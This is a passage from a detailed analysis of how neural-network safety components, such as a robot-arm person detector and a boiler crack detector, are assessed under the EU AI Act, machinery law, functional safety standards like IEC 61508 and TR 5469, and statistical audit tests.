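Article 15 requires an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout a system's life, but sets no minimum for any of them (artificialintelligenceact.eu, *Article 15*). Providers must declare the level of accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use, and Article 13 adds that they must have tested the system against those levels. The Commission must also encourage the development of benchmarks and methods for measuring performance, but it has no such duty for explanations.

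An examiner can test a declared figure and refute it. If the provider states in the instructions that a network misses 2 per cent of cracks and the notified body finds that it misses 10 per cent, the provider has to correct the figure or the network. An examiner who finds a heat map unhelpful is in a weaker position, because the provider can answer that its users find it helpful, and the Act contains no criterion for deciding who is right.

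A figure can also mislead, especially if the provider chooses a flattering metric. If 10 out of 1,000 weld scans show a crack, a network that never reports one is right on the other 990. The provider can then declare an accuracy of 99 per cent, although the network misses every crack. The Act lets the provider choose the metric unless a standard specifies one, so a notified body has to ask for the miss rate and the false alarm rate separately.

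For robustness, Article 15 requires providers to make their systems as resilient as possible to errors and faults, for example through backup or fail-safe plans. The motion-detection software that runs beside the network in the Fraunhofer prototype is one such backup. An examiner can test it by making the network fail and checking whether the arm stops. Article 15 also covers inputs manipulated to make a model err, and an examiner can test the system on these too.

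Legally, a system that breaches Article 13 fails the assessment, just as one that breaches Article 15 does. A notified body could refuse a certificate because the output is unintelligible or the instructions include no guidance on how to read it. Beyond these clear failures, the Act gives the body little basis for preferring a faithful explanation to one that is only plausible. Most of the explanation Article 13 requires could therefore end up as mere documentation.

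### The robot camera since July 2026

Before the Omnibus, the Machinery Regulation's predecessor was listed in Section A of the AI Act's Annex I, so a company selling the robot camera might have had to comply with both laws in full. The Omnibus put the Machinery Regulation in Section B. The only AI Act provisions that apply to high-risk systems in that section are the classification rule in Article 6(1), the new rules on real-world testing and a group of closing articles. The rules on regulatory sandboxes, which are supervised test schemes, can also apply once machinery law contains the AI requirements. Articles 11, 13, 14, 15 and 86 no longer apply directly to the camera.

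The change was proposed at short notice and long remained contentious, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI* by KAN, a German body that represents occupational safety in standardisation. The law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) reports that the European Parliament had wanted to move all the product laws to Section B, but the final text moved only machinery. The Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026) records 423 votes for the amended text, 57 against and 174 abstentions.

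The requirements are supposed to return through the Machinery Regulation. The European Union instructed the Commission to add them by delegated acts, which are rules the Commission adopts under powers lawmakers have given it. The acts must reflect the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems, including Articles 11, 13, 14 and 15, as well as its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and reporting serious incidents.

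According to the Official Journal, the acts must apply by 2 August 2028, though Cuatrecasas gives that date as the deadline for adopting them. The Commission must adopt them earlier because Parliament and the Council of the EU have at least two months to object. If the Commission uses all the time available, companies could sell the camera under the new machinery law for more than eighteen months without any of the AI Act's duties on interpretation.

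Some of Article 14's wording will be difficult to transfer because nobody has time to interpret the camera's output before it stops the arm. A version for such a system could require that a technician be able to see afterwards why the arm stopped, or that the people nearby know which situations the camera handles badly. The second requirement would do more for their safety, and meeting it takes test results rather than explanations of individual outputs.

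The instruction to the Commission omits Article 43 and Annex VII. The AI Act will give a notified body for boilers an express right to the training data and, as a last resort, to the model. Unless the Commission does more than the instruction requires, a body that examines the robot camera will have to rely on whatever access machinery law gives it.

The delegated acts will also cover only AI systems that are high-risk under Article 6(1), which means only those for which machinery law requires an outside assessment. A person detector listed in Part A of the Machinery Regulation's Annex I clearly meets this condition. One listed in Part B probably does too, even if its manufacturer can use harmonised standards to avoid a notified body, because under the Omnibus a system can still be high-risk when its manufacturer has that choice. But the AI requirements will not apply to the camera that checks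 castings for the lathe if machinery law lets the camera's manufacturer assess it alone, as the narrow reading of "self-evolving behaviour" may allow.

### A crack detector in a boiler

Pressure equipment is still in Section A. Suppose a manufacturer fits a boiler with acoustic sensors and a network that lowers the pressure when it detects a growing crack. The network is a safety component because its purpose is to prevent a burst. If pressure equipment law requires a notified body for this boiler, the network is high-risk and the AI Act applies to it directly from 2 August 2028.

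The manufacturer would then have to document the network's general logic and training data, state its accuracy in the instructions, and tell the boiler's operators how to interpret an alarm. The operators must also be able to override the network or bring the boiler to a safe state. An explanation that gives the position of a suspected crack could help them, because they could send someone to inspect that spot. The notified body could also check such an explanation by running the system on a test vessel with a crack in a known place.

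Two provisions could reduce these duties. Under one, the Commission is to specify by 2 August 2027 where product laws in Section A already give equivalent or better protection, so that some of the AI Act's requirements need not apply in full. It may limit Articles 11, 13, 14 and 15, among others. Existing rules on pressure testing and material strength do not seem equivalent to a duty to make a network's alarms interpretable, but the Commission has not yet decided.

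The other provision is a grace period. If a manufacturer lawfully sells even one unit of a given type and model before 2 August 2028, it can keep selling that model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. A manufacturer could therefore sell the same frozen network for years without ever submitting the explanations the Act requires. Improving the network might end the exemption, which gives the manufacturer some reason not to retrain a detector that misses too many cracks.

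### The missing standards

Until harmonised standards exist, notified bodies have to decide for themselves what "appropriate" accuracy and "sufficiently transparent" operation mean. CEN and CENELEC, two European standards organisations, are writing the standards in a joint committee. They have been slow, and the European Union gave this as one reason for postponing the high-risk duties. The Commission had proposed that the duties start only after it confirmed that standards were available, but Parliament and the Council insisted on fixed dates, so the duties will now begin even if the standards are late again.

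CEN and CENELEC shortened their procedure in October 2025. *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes a new drafting group that passes its texts to the working groups for final comments and then to a public enquiry. If the result of the enquiry is positive, the organisations skip the usual formal vote, and the committee deals with any comments in the next version of the standard. The text on explanations could therefore be published unchanged even if an expert correctly objected that it was too vague. The law firm CMS reports that several committee members warned that the faster procedure could undermine consensus and have serious unintended consequences.

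The European Commission's *General FAQ* expected the first standards to be published in 2026, after which the Commission reviews whether to cite them in the Official Journal. The committee also plans an overview report, but this will not give products any presumption of conformity, according to StandICT.eu's *Overview and architecture of standards in support of the EU AI Act*. The wait may be shorter for machinery than the change of section suggests, because until machinery law has its own AI standards, a manufacturer can use standards cited under the AI Act to show that the robot camera meets the corresponding requirements.

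How these standards will deal with explanations is still largely undecided. In its formal request for them, the European Commission describes such standards as technology-neutral and performance-based. A standard of this kind would state what an explanation has to achieve, for example how often a trained inspector must recognise a false result with its help, and would not prescribe SHAP or any other method. Writing such a rule requires an agreed measure of explanation quality, which Denzel and colleagues found to be missing.

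The draft on conformity assessment, prEN 18285, is the most likely to affect examiners directly. VDE expects it to specify the types of evidence needed for each requirement of the Act. For Articles 13 and 14, the committee could ask for a trial with users, a sample of heat maps or just a clear manual. A notified body could learn only from the trial whether people catch more of the network's mistakes.

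## How functional safety standards treat a neural network

European law does not set a figure for how dependable the robot camera must be, and the European standards on AI are not ready. For conventional protective equipment, such as light barriers, engineers take this figure from functional safety standards. The International Electrotechnical Commission's IEC 61508 covers all kinds of electronic safety systems, and Europe has adopted it as EN 61508. ISO 13849 applies similar ideas to machine controls.

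Under both standards, a risk assessment sets a target level for each safety function. Engineers then calculate how often the hardware is likely to fail by chance and follow prescribed methods to keep mistakes out of the design. The risk assessment is much the same for a system with a neural network, but it is hard to decide what kind of fault a wrong decision by the network is.

### How a risk becomes a target

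ISO 13849-1 derives the target from three judgements: whether an injury would be slight or serious, whether people face the hazard rarely or often, and whether they could avoid it. These give one of five performance levels, from PL a (lowest) to PL e. The robot arm could crush a hand, and workers pass it many times a shift, so the target is PL d if the arm moves slowly enough for them to step aside and PL e if it doesn't.

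IEC 61508 uses the four safety integrity levels (SIL) and also considers how likely the dangerous event is. Both scales correspond to ranges for the number of dangerous failures per hour:

| Dangerous failures per hour | IEC 61508 | ISO 13849 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | none | PL a |
| 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | SIL 1 | PL b |
| 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 | PL c |
| 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | SIL 2 | PL d |
| 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | SIL 3 | PL e |
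| 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ | SIL 4 | none |

SIL 2 and PL d both allow at most one dangerous failure per million hours of continuous operation, or about 114 years. The Fraunhofer team's target for its camera, fewer than 10⁻⁵ failures per hour, meets only SIL 1.

For safety functions that rarely have to act, such as an emergency shutdown in a chemical plant, IEC 61508 counts failures per demand instead of per hour. The robot camera has to act many times a day, so the hourly figures apply to it.

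### Random and systematic faults

Nobody can predict when a particular relay contact will weld shut or a particular memory chip will lose a bit, but manufacturers know roughly how often such faults occur, so engineers can calculate a failure rate for the whole device. Suppose the camera's electronics develop a dangerous fault 2 × 10⁻⁶ times per hour, and a self-test catches 90 per cent of these faults and stops the arm in time. In a single-channel design, the remaining rate is 2 × 10⁻⁶ × (1 − 0.9) = 2 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is within the range for SIL 2.

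Systematic failures come from mistakes. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), a technical report usually known as TR 5469, repeats the IEC 61508 definition of a systematic failure as one "related in a deterministic way to a certain cause". Under this definition, only a change to something like the design, the manufacturing process or the operating procedures can eliminate the failure. For example, a program that fails to respond to the light beam whenever two buttons are down at once will do so every time until someone fixes it.

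Engineers do not calculate a rate for such mistakes. Instead, the software part of the standard, IEC 61508-3, lists techniques, including coding rules, reviews and tests that run every statement in the program, and recommends more of them at higher levels. In *Assurance Cases as Foundation Stone for Auditing AI-enabled and Autonomous Systems*, Fraunhofer researchers Adler and Klaes (2022) point out that all software faults count as systematic, so the failure rates in the table above never apply to software. The standards have no measure of how well the techniques work. A SIL 2 certificate for a program means that its developers used the methods for SIL 2, and nobody has to show that the program fails less than once in a million hours.

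### Why a missed worker fits neither category

Suppose the network fails to detect a crouching worker. No component has broken, and the same image would produce the same miss again, so the failure is by definition systematic. But the techniques in the tables would not have prevented it, because they mostly find places where a program departs from its specification, and no specification describes crouching workers.

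Correcting the mistake is also harder than in ordinary software, where a programmer can change one faulty line and test that change. With a network, engineers would add pictures of crouching workers to the training data and train it again. According to TR 5469, which the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), engineers cannot be certain what effect such data will have, and it may weaken what the network learned about other risks.

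A neural network is deterministic, but the scenes it processes vary so much that its errors look random and seem to follow a rate. Adler and Klaes compare this rate with the levels in the table. They report that networks for common classification tasks are wrong in between one in ten and one in a thousand cases, whereas SIL 4 allows at most one failure in 10,000 demands. Because SIL 4 is the strictest level, this comparison makes the gap look larger than it often is. SIL 1 allows up to one failure in ten demands, which many classifiers would achieve.

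The hourly targets are much harder to meet. If somebody approaches the robot arm ten times an hour, the camera must miss fewer than one approach in ten million to meet SIL 2, and confirming that by testing would take millions of hours. The Fraunhofer team's figure for nine successive misses is about 4 × 10⁻⁶, which at ten approaches an hour gives about 4 × 10⁻⁵ failures per hour. That is four times the team's limit and too high for any SIL. With twelve images instead of nine, the same formula gives about 6.5 × 10⁻⁷ failures per hour, which is within SIL 2.

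Three more images, a fraction of a second of video, would therefore take the camera from no SIL to SIL 2. This is implausible because the formula treats the misses as independent. Engineers can often defend that assumption for chance failures in separate pieces of hardware, but it fits a systematic fault poorly, since such a fault recurs as long as its cause is present.

### What IEC 61508 contains on artificial intelligence

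The current edition of IEC 61508 dates from 2010. Its software tables include one row on the subject, "Artificial intelligence – fault correction". The standard makes no recommendation for or against the technique at SIL 1 and marks it as not recommended at SIL 2 to 4. A developer may still use it at those higher levels, but should justify the choice and agree it with the assessor.

The row concerns AI that corrects faults in a running system. A person detector does not do this, so read literally, the row does not cover the robot camera. In practice, engineers have taken the standard to advise against AI in safety-related systems generally, even for diagnosis. TR 5469 notes that the row is under review.

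TR 5469 is the main attempt so far to fill the gap. As a technical report it offers information and sets no requirements, so nobody can certify a camera against it. It sorts uses of AI along two scales. One is the usage level, which depends on what the AI does in relation to the safety function. The examples here are for the robot arm:

| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Part of the safety system, can make automatic decisions | A network that stops the arm when it detects a person |
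| A2 | Part of the safety system, makes no automatic decisions | A network that checks the camera lens for dirt |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can decide automatically | A tool that tunes when the arm stops |
| B2 | Used only in development, with no automatic decisions | A tool that suggests scenes for testing |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly | A network that slows the arm so that a safety sensor has to stop it less often |
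| D | Outside the safety function and isolated from it | A network that counts finished parts |

The other scale is the technology class. AI belongs in Class I if engineers can develop and review it under the existing functional safety standards. It belongs in Class II if those standards are not enough but engineers can identify additional requirements and methods that reduce the risk sufficiently. It belongs in Class III if they cannot identify such requirements and methods. At usage level D, the existing standards suffice for every class because the AI cannot influence the safety function. At the other levels, ISO/IEC knew of no adequate methods for Class III when it published the report. The report also excludes systems that continue to learn in use from those levels, so the robot camera would need a frozen model.

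One product can contain parts from several classes. The libraries that run a network are ordinary code and can be Class I, while a deep learning model is more likely to be Class II or III. TR 5469 gives no test score or network size that separates Class II from Class III, so the developer must argue for Class II and the assessor must decide whether to accept the argument.

For Class II, TR 5469 concentrates on how engineers build and test the network. They start from the hazard analysis and check four things: whether the data include the hazardous scenes it names, such as people hidden behind a vehicle; whether the test scenes cover all reasonable variations, such as different vehicles and lighting; whether the test scenes are numerous and diverse enough; and whether the network gives stable results for scenes that a person would group together. TR 5469 mentions explanation techniques only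 under the last check, as something to consider.

In *Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems*, a comment on TR 5469, Ladkin (2024) considers it still an open question how to verify a machine-learned component in a safety-critical application.

### The next edition and TS 22440

The classes will soon matter more because the next edition of IEC 61508 relies on them. The British Standards Institution's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* gives the draft scope. The new edition would apply to Class I software by itself and to Class II software in combination with ISO/IEC TS 22440. It would not cover Class III software, but a note allows engineers to apply safety integrity levels (SILs) to the hardware that runs software of any class. A manufacturer might therefore advertise a SIL 2 computer running a Class III network, and a careless buyer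 could assume that the rating covers the network's decisions.

Neither document is finished. IEC completed the enquiry on the draft of Part 3, which covers software, in May 2025 (IEC, 2025). It scheduled the final-draft vote on Part 2, which covers hardware, to close on 13 November 2026. The 61508 Association's *Standards Development* gives early 2027 as the expected date for the new edition.

ISO/IEC TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, is the successor to TR 5469. It is a technical specification, so it can set requirements. A joint group of AI and functional safety experts is writing it, and the comment period for a committee draft of Part 3 closed on 11 April 2026. According to BSI, Part 3 will contain examples of application, including conventional safety functions that protect people from a system using AI. If the new edition of IEC 61508 is published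 before TS 22440, it will refer developers of Class II networks to requirements that are not yet available.

### Whether an explanation can change the class

TR 5469 treats transparency and explainability as one group of properties among several, alongside the level of automation, the complexity of the surroundings, resistance to malicious inputs, hardware and the maturity of the technology. It defines explainability as the ability to express the important factors behind a result in a way people understand. Transparency means that the right people can get appropriate information about the system's internal processes. *Functional Safety and AI technologies* (Mariani, 2023), a presentation on the report, also lists interpretability, explainability, robustness and verifiability among the desirable properties, but its example acceptance criteria measure performance on pixels, images, sequences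 and whole datasets.

Under TR 5469, a Class II system could "theoretically" move to Class I, but only if people could fully explain the model's behaviour. In practice this suits very simple models. Engineers might train a formula with three weights, check each weight against what they know of the physics, and then follow the existing standards. They could also study a trained network, work out the rule it has learned and program that rule as conventional software. The examiner would then assess the program, since the network would not be part of the product.

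A partial explanation of a network does not change its class. According to TR 5469, understanding what the middle layers do is not enough to justify safe behaviour, because unexplained processing in other layers can invalidate the explanation. The report describes heat maps as useful for understanding particular decisions and possibly for audits, but it also states that explanations of black-box models are always incomplete. No heat map can therefore meet the condition for Class I. Even decision trees, often considered easy to follow, can become too complex to understand in real applications.

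Under TR 5469, moving a system from Class III to Class II depends on whether engineers can identify the properties it needs and the methods that achieve them. They choose these properties case by case. An explanation method could therefore move a system to Class II if explainability was one of the chosen properties and the only one still missing, but TR 5469 has no rule that an explanation alone is enough. An explanation also doesn't affect the usage level. A note describes explainability and the other properties as highly relevant to the classification, but none of the usage level definitions mentions explainability.

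An explanation may still be useful within Class II if it reveals a problem. Suppose heat maps suggest that the network recognises workers by their yellow vests. The system is required to stop for anyone, so an examiner could demand tests with visitors in ordinary clothes. Heat maps that highlight heads and legs would not justify fewer tests, because the network might still fail on people in poses it has never seen.

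There has been one attempt to make explainability count directly towards a safety integrity level. It uses a Self-Enforcing Network, a small neural network with two layers, to grade AI methods for use in machinery. The developer enters how well a method meets 44 requirements, including hazard analysis, the quality of test data and explainability. The network compares the answers with four profiles that experts drew up by hand: SIL 1, SIL 2, SIL 3 and unsuitable. For each profile *j* it calculates a score

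aⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ / (1 + |wᵢⱼxᵢ|),

where *xᵢ* is the degree to which the method meets requirement *i* and *wᵢⱼ* is the weight of that requirement in the profile.

The developers then use Shapley values to show which requirements produced the grade. In game theory, a Shapley value is a player's fair share of a joint result, based on what the player adds on average to every possible group of the others. Here each requirement adds its own term to the sum, so its Shapley value is that term. This shortcut would not work for the pixels of a camera image in a deep network, where the effect of one pixel depends on the others.

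In the developers' trial, a small deterministic network with an explanation component was closest to SIL 2, while a deep learning method without explanations was unsuitable. A deep learning method with some work on explanations was closest to SIL 1 by one calculation and unsuitable by the other. That version also included more hazard analysis, so the improvement was not due to explanations alone.

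Explainability raises the grade because the experts chose to give it twice the weight of the general requirements. The trial contains no evidence that a method with explanations overlooks fewer people, and the developers acknowledge that a broader group of experts should set the values. The Shapley values explain only the grade on the checklist, so an examiner could not use them to find out why a camera missed someone.

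### Putting a conventional safety channel around the network

Engineers can avoid most of these questions by not relying on the network for safety. A conventional device, called a safety channel here, limits the harm the network can cause, and the examiner assesses that device under the existing standards. TR 5469 favours this kind of robust architecture over improving the AI alone. It describes a backup that takes over when a monitor detects unsafe behaviour, and a "safety cage" that lets through only outputs within safe limits.

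For the robot arm, the safety channel could be a laser scanner, which measures the distance to whatever reflects its beam. The scanner stops the arm when anything enters a zone around it. The network monitors the area further out, slows the arm when a person approaches, and lets it run at full speed when only vehicles pass.

The stopping time determines the size of the zone. Suppose the scanner and the arm together take half a second to stop the arm from full speed, and a person walks at 1.6 metres per second. The person covers 0.8 metres in that time, so the zone must extend at least 0.8 metres beyond the arm's reach, plus an allowance for an outstretched hand. If the network misses the person, the arm keeps moving at full speed until the scanner stops it, which still happens before the person can touch it.

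This moves the network from usage level A1 to level C, because the network now affects only how often the scanner has to act. The examiner has to check that the scanner meets PL d, that the zone is large enough at full speed, and that nothing the network does can delay or cancel a stop. To test the last of these, the examiner could replace the network with a program that always reports an empty hall, walk a test dummy towards the arm and see whether the arm stops in time. If it does, the arm is safe even with a network that misses everybody, and the examiner doesn't need to know how the real network recognises people.

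However, the scanner also stops the arm for vehicles, which the Fraunhofer team used a network to avoid. If the network can cancel the scanner's stop whenever it detects only a vehicle, a worker it misses beside the vehicle is in danger, and the network is back at level A1. The motion-detection software in the Fraunhofer prototype has the same problem, at least if it reacts to anything that moves. It halts the arm for every vehicle unless the network can overrule the software, in which case the software no longer protects people the network misses.

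TR 5469 acknowledges that when the limits are too tight, the learned component behaves like the limiter and loses its purpose. Adler and Klaes see this as a general weakness of conventional protection, which responds to few features of a situation. A mobile robot with a simple emergency stop will halt in many places where a more perceptive one could safely steer around a person.

Sometimes no conventional channel can perform the required function. Ericsson Klein and Alverstedt Karlsson's prototype admits authorised workers to a hazardous area. A scanner at the entrance could detect a person, but not whether that person has permission to enter. If the scanner kept the machine stopped for everyone, there would be no reason to recognise anyone.

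A second network is a weaker substitute. If two networks each miss a quarter of the people in a set of hard images and their misses are independent, together they will miss about 6 per cent. If they tend to miss the same hidden or crouching people, the figure stays close to 25 per cent. TR 5469 therefore recommends making the two as different as possible, for example with separate development teams, training data and sensors. The examiner would still need tests to show that the networks miss different people.

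### How a sensor manufacturer sees certification

When the network has to perform the safety function itself, developers need another way to convince an examiner. Locherer, Kordovan and colleagues report in *The Missing Link to Safe AI Homologation* (2026) that there is still no systematic method that notified bodies accept for assessing AI safety components, unlike for conventional software. They write from the developer's perspective, and two of them work for ifm electronic, a German sensor manufacturer.

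One concern for Locherer and colleagues is that standard tests lose their value when applied to a neural network. Examiners of conventional sensors use test objects, such as a black cylinder that the sensor must detect. If a scanner detects the cylinder at the required distance, there is good physical reason to expect that it will detect a leg of similar size and darkness. A network, however, might learn to recognise the cylinder without getting any better at recognising legs. Developers who know the test catalogue could cause this accidentally by including the test objects in the training data. Locherer and colleagues suggest that the certification body could build its own representative dataset and keep it hidden from developers, or supervise the project closely while it is under way.

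Their main proposal is an assurance argument, or assurance case. The developer starts with a claim, such as that the camera is acceptably safe in a given hall, and divides it into smaller claims until a test or analysis can support each one directly. Adler and Klaes recommend the same approach as an alternative to tables of techniques. They argue that a conventional standard leaves its reasoning implicit, so an auditor can check that the developer followed every prescribed step but can't see why those steps make this particular system safe. With an assurance case, the auditor can challenge the reasoning as well as the evidence.

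Locherer and colleagues want claims that developers can measure, including after sale. Their example is a monitor that raises an alert if a person detector misses somebody in five successive images. The alert means that a claim in the argument no longer holds, and the developer must investigate. However, a detector cannot report its own misses, so the monitor needs another source of information. On the robot arm, the laser scanner could provide it. Whenever the scanner stopped the arm, somebody could check the stored images for a person the network had missed.

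The proposal gives explanations a limited role. The assessor must understand the model well enough to judge whether it suits the task, so Locherer and colleagues advise developers to start with simple models and compact networks. But the evidence in their person-detection example is a count of misses, which a developer can produce without explaining any of them. Locherer and colleagues expect the approach to suit large companies better than small ones, which may lack the money and staff. Customers would also have to accept monitoring and updates in their factories for as long as they use the sensor, and some may refuse.

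## Statistical tests in certifiers' audit catalogues

An assurance argument for the robot camera needs a figure for how often the network misses people, and an examiner needs a reason to trust that figure. TÜV AUSTRIA, a testing and certification company, has been working on this problem with the Johannes Kepler University Linz since 2019. They developed an audit catalogue for machine learning, which TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have applied to several systems already in use. *Safe and Certifiable AI Systems* (Schweighofer, Brune and colleagues, 2025) describes the catalogue's second edition. The core of this edition is a statistical test of how well the system performs, and it also covers software security, ethics and data protection.

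The certificate confirms only that a system meets the catalogue's requirements. As of September 2025, it did not count as an accredited assessment or as the notified-body assessment that the AI Act requires for some systems. Schweighofer and colleagues, however, expected the catalogue to satisfy the standards then being prepared.

The ideas behind the test come from *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing*, a position paper on the draft AI Act by Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023). They criticised the draft for requiring a huge volume of documentation without defining any testable level of quality. They compared a network to a knife that cuts broccoli and ripe watermelons but unexpectedly fails on one variety of apple. Nobody can work out from a deep network's design where it will fail in this way, so Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms want examiners to measure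 how often it fails. This requires a precise definition of where the system will be used, a minimum performance derived from the risk, and a statistical test on independent samples. Doms works for TÜV AUSTRIA, which sells such tests, but the reasoning is standard statistics.

### Defining where the system will be used

A detection rate is of little use to an examiner who does not know which parts or people it refers to. The catalogue requires the developer to describe the intended use and operating conditions, the technical requirements for the inputs (such as the resolution of the photographs), and the sampling procedure. The description of the sampling procedure allows an outsider to repeat the test.

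Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a system that detects scratches in the paint of metal parts, 80 per cent of which are blue and 20 per cent red. The system judges 80 per cent of the test parts correctly. With a simple random sample, it could reach this figure by judging every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly. If the developer tested equal numbers of each colour, a system that was perfect on blue parts would still have to judge 60 per cent of the red parts correctly to score 80 per cent overall.

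Equal sampling guards against failure on the rarer colour, but the result no longer equals the share of correct decisions in ordinary production. A prospective buyer therefore needs to know which sampling method the developer used. Crouching workers are the robot camera's equivalent of the red parts. They may appear in so few scenes that a network could miss all of them and still have an excellent average.

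Readers may disagree about what a written definition covers, such as whether "workers in a production hall" includes a visitor lying on the floor after a fall. Schweighofer and colleagues follow product liability law and ask how an average informed user would understand the text. This gives the examiner a standard to argue from, but the examiner must still make a judgement that no statistical test can replace.

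### Setting the minimum performance

Nessler and colleagues treat the likelihood of a failure as a target that the network has to meet, whereas engineers in conventional risk management usually take it as given. Suppose one casting in 1,000 has a dangerous crack, and the manufacturer decides that at most one in 100,000 may leave the factory with such a crack undetected. The network may then miss at most 1 per cent of the cracks, because 0.001 × 0.01 = 0.00001.

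The examiner also needs a significance level, typically 5 per cent, which limits the chance of approving a system that falls short of the minimum. Schweighofer and colleagues allow a stricter level for critical requirements and say the choice should depend on how much risk the developers are willing to bear. This is an odd criterion for a safety device, because the worker beside the robot bears most of the risk.

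### Keeping the test data independent

Nessler and colleagues want examiners to draw the test samples at random after training has ended. No information about the samples may reach the training process, whether through similar training data or through what the engineers know. They therefore reject fixed test sets, even ones that experts assemble specially for certification. They argue that because a certificate is worth money, nobody could rule out that some knowledge of such a set had influenced the training.

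If a certification body kept its own hidden dataset, as Locherer and colleagues suggest it could, it would have to keep replacing the images. Even if the body never showed them to anyone, the developer would learn something about them from each test result. A developer who fails, adjusts the network and tries again may end up with a network that works better on the hidden images than in the factory.

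Most of the contamination Schweighofer and colleagues describe is accidental. In one well-known case, researchers trained a network to detect pneumonia using 112,120 chest X-rays of 30,805 patients. They split the images at random, so X-rays of the same patient appeared in both the training and test sets. The network learned to recognise individual patients, and its performance dropped when the researchers corrected the mistake. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have found developers using images from one video sequence for both training and testing.

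A developer could easily make the same mistake with the robot camera by putting similar successive frames in both the training and test sets. Bureau Veritas recommends in its guidelines that the training set share no instances with the other datasets, but splitting the frames this way would still follow that advice, because each frame is a separate instance. The test samples also have to be independent of each other, so 300 frames of one worker crossing the hall are closer to one test than to 300.

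### The binomial test

Suppose the paint inspection system must be right at least 90 per cent of the time. The examiner starts by assuming that it is no better than this, and approves it only if the test result would be improbable on that assumption. For a system that is right exactly 90 per cent of the time, the probability of at least *k* correct decisions on *n* parts is

p = Σᵢ₌ₖⁿ C(n, i) × 0.9ⁱ × 0.1ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

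where C(*n*, *i*) is the number of ways to choose *i* parts out of *n*. The system passes if *p* is below 0.05. Schweighofer and colleagues work through two cases:

| Parts tested | Correct decisions | p | Lower confidence limit | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | 0.117 | 88.5 per cent | Fail |
| 200 | 188 | 0.032 | 90.4 per cent | Pass |

The system is right on 94 per cent of the parts in both cases. With 100 parts, however, a system whose true accuracy is only 90 per cent would do at least this well about 12 per cent of the time, so the examiner can't exclude luck. The system would need 96 correct decisions out of 100 to pass.

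A good system can fail a test. One whose true accuracy is 94 per cent would pass the 100-part test only about 28 per cent of the time, and the 200-part test a little under 60 per cent of the time. Good systems therefore often fail small tests, which gives developers a reason to pay for larger ones.

An examiner needs the sample size to judge whether a score just above the minimum could be due to chance. In the sample report in its guidelines, Bureau Veritas accepts a test accuracy of 0.905 against a minimum of 0.90 without stating how many images the developer used. With 1,000 images, *p* would be about 0.3, far too high to pass TÜV AUSTRIA's test. The developer would need roughly 9,700 images for a lead of half a percentage point to be convincing.

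Accuracy also combines misses with false alarms. Schweighofer and colleagues list relying on accuracy alone among the mistakes they have seen in audits. For a crack detector, the examiner should run the same test on only the cracked parts.

### Tests without a single miss

The calculation becomes simple when the system makes no mistakes. If a network independently detects each crack with probability *q*, it detects all of *n* cracks with probability *q*ⁿ. To show at the 5 per cent level that *q* is above some minimum, the examiner needs enough cracks that a network whose *q* equals that minimum would have less than a 5 per cent chance of detecting them all.

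For a minimum of 90 per cent, 0.9²⁹ is about 0.047, so 29 detections in 29 cracks are enough. For 99 per cent, 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.0495, so the network has to find 299 out of 299. A single miss makes the test considerably longer:

| Claim, with 95 per cent confidence | No misses | One miss |
|---|---|---|
| The network detects at least 90 per cent | 29 of 29 | 45 of 46 |
| The network detects at least 99 per cent | 299 of 299 | 472 of 473 |

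The castings manufacturer can tolerate a miss rate of 1 per cent, so it would need the second row of the table. The chance that the network is good enough also depends on what the examiner knows besides the test results, so "95 per cent confidence" does not mean that this chance is 95 per cent. Some nuclear engineers use Bayesian calculations to include that other knowledge.

For the robot camera, the target is a rate per hour. If dangerous failures happen independently at a constant rate λ, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is e^(−λT). Setting this to 0.05 gives T = ln 20 / λ, or about 3 / λ. To show that the rate is below 10⁻⁶ per hour, the upper limit for SIL 2, the camera has to run for about 3.0 million hours (more than 340 years) without a dangerous failure. If one failure occurs, the requirement rises to about 4.7 million hours.

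A manufacturer could split the testing time across 100 identical cameras and finish in about three and a half years. All the cameras would have to run the same frozen model in halls that match the system's specified operating environment, and each would need a laser scanner or similar device to detect what it misses. Few manufacturers would wait that long to sell a sensor. Testing alone can support a modest claim about a crack detector, but it is unlikely to establish the hourly failure rate required of a network that protects people by itself.

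### When defects are rare

The figure of 299 is the number of cracks needed, not the number of castings. If one casting in 1,000 has a crack, a random sample would need about 299,000 castings to include that many cracks. Someone would also have to determine the true condition of each casting by another method, such as cutting it open. Checking only the castings the network rejects would be much cheaper but would never reveal a crack the network missed.

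The number of test cracks required grows with the number of groups for which the examiner wants separate assurance. To show 99 per cent detection for each of four crack types in each of five alloys, the manufacturer needs 299 cracks for each of the 20 combinations, or 5,980 in total, and the network must find them all.

Rare classes are already a problem in the Swiss scheme by CertX and the Zurich University of Applied Sciences. In *Certification Scheme For Artificial Intelligence Based Systems*, Billeter, Brunner and colleagues demonstrate the scheme on a network that detects construction vehicles. They compiled 12,963 images and set aside 5 per cent for testing. The images show 456 mobile cranes, so the test set should contain about 23. Showing 90 per cent detection with 95 per cent confidence takes at least 29 cranes, all of them detected. With 23, even a perfect result would show only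 about 88 per cent at that confidence.

Developers can reduce the effort by sampling critical cases more often than they occur and correcting for this in the calculation, or by adding synthetic samples. Nessler and colleagues accept both, but only with a precise mathematical argument for the specific application. Their caution seems justified because an artificial crack may be easier to see than a natural one. TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have met developers who simulated certain operating conditions with image filters instead of photographing them, and so never trained or tested the network on the real conditions.

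### Repeated tests and retrained models

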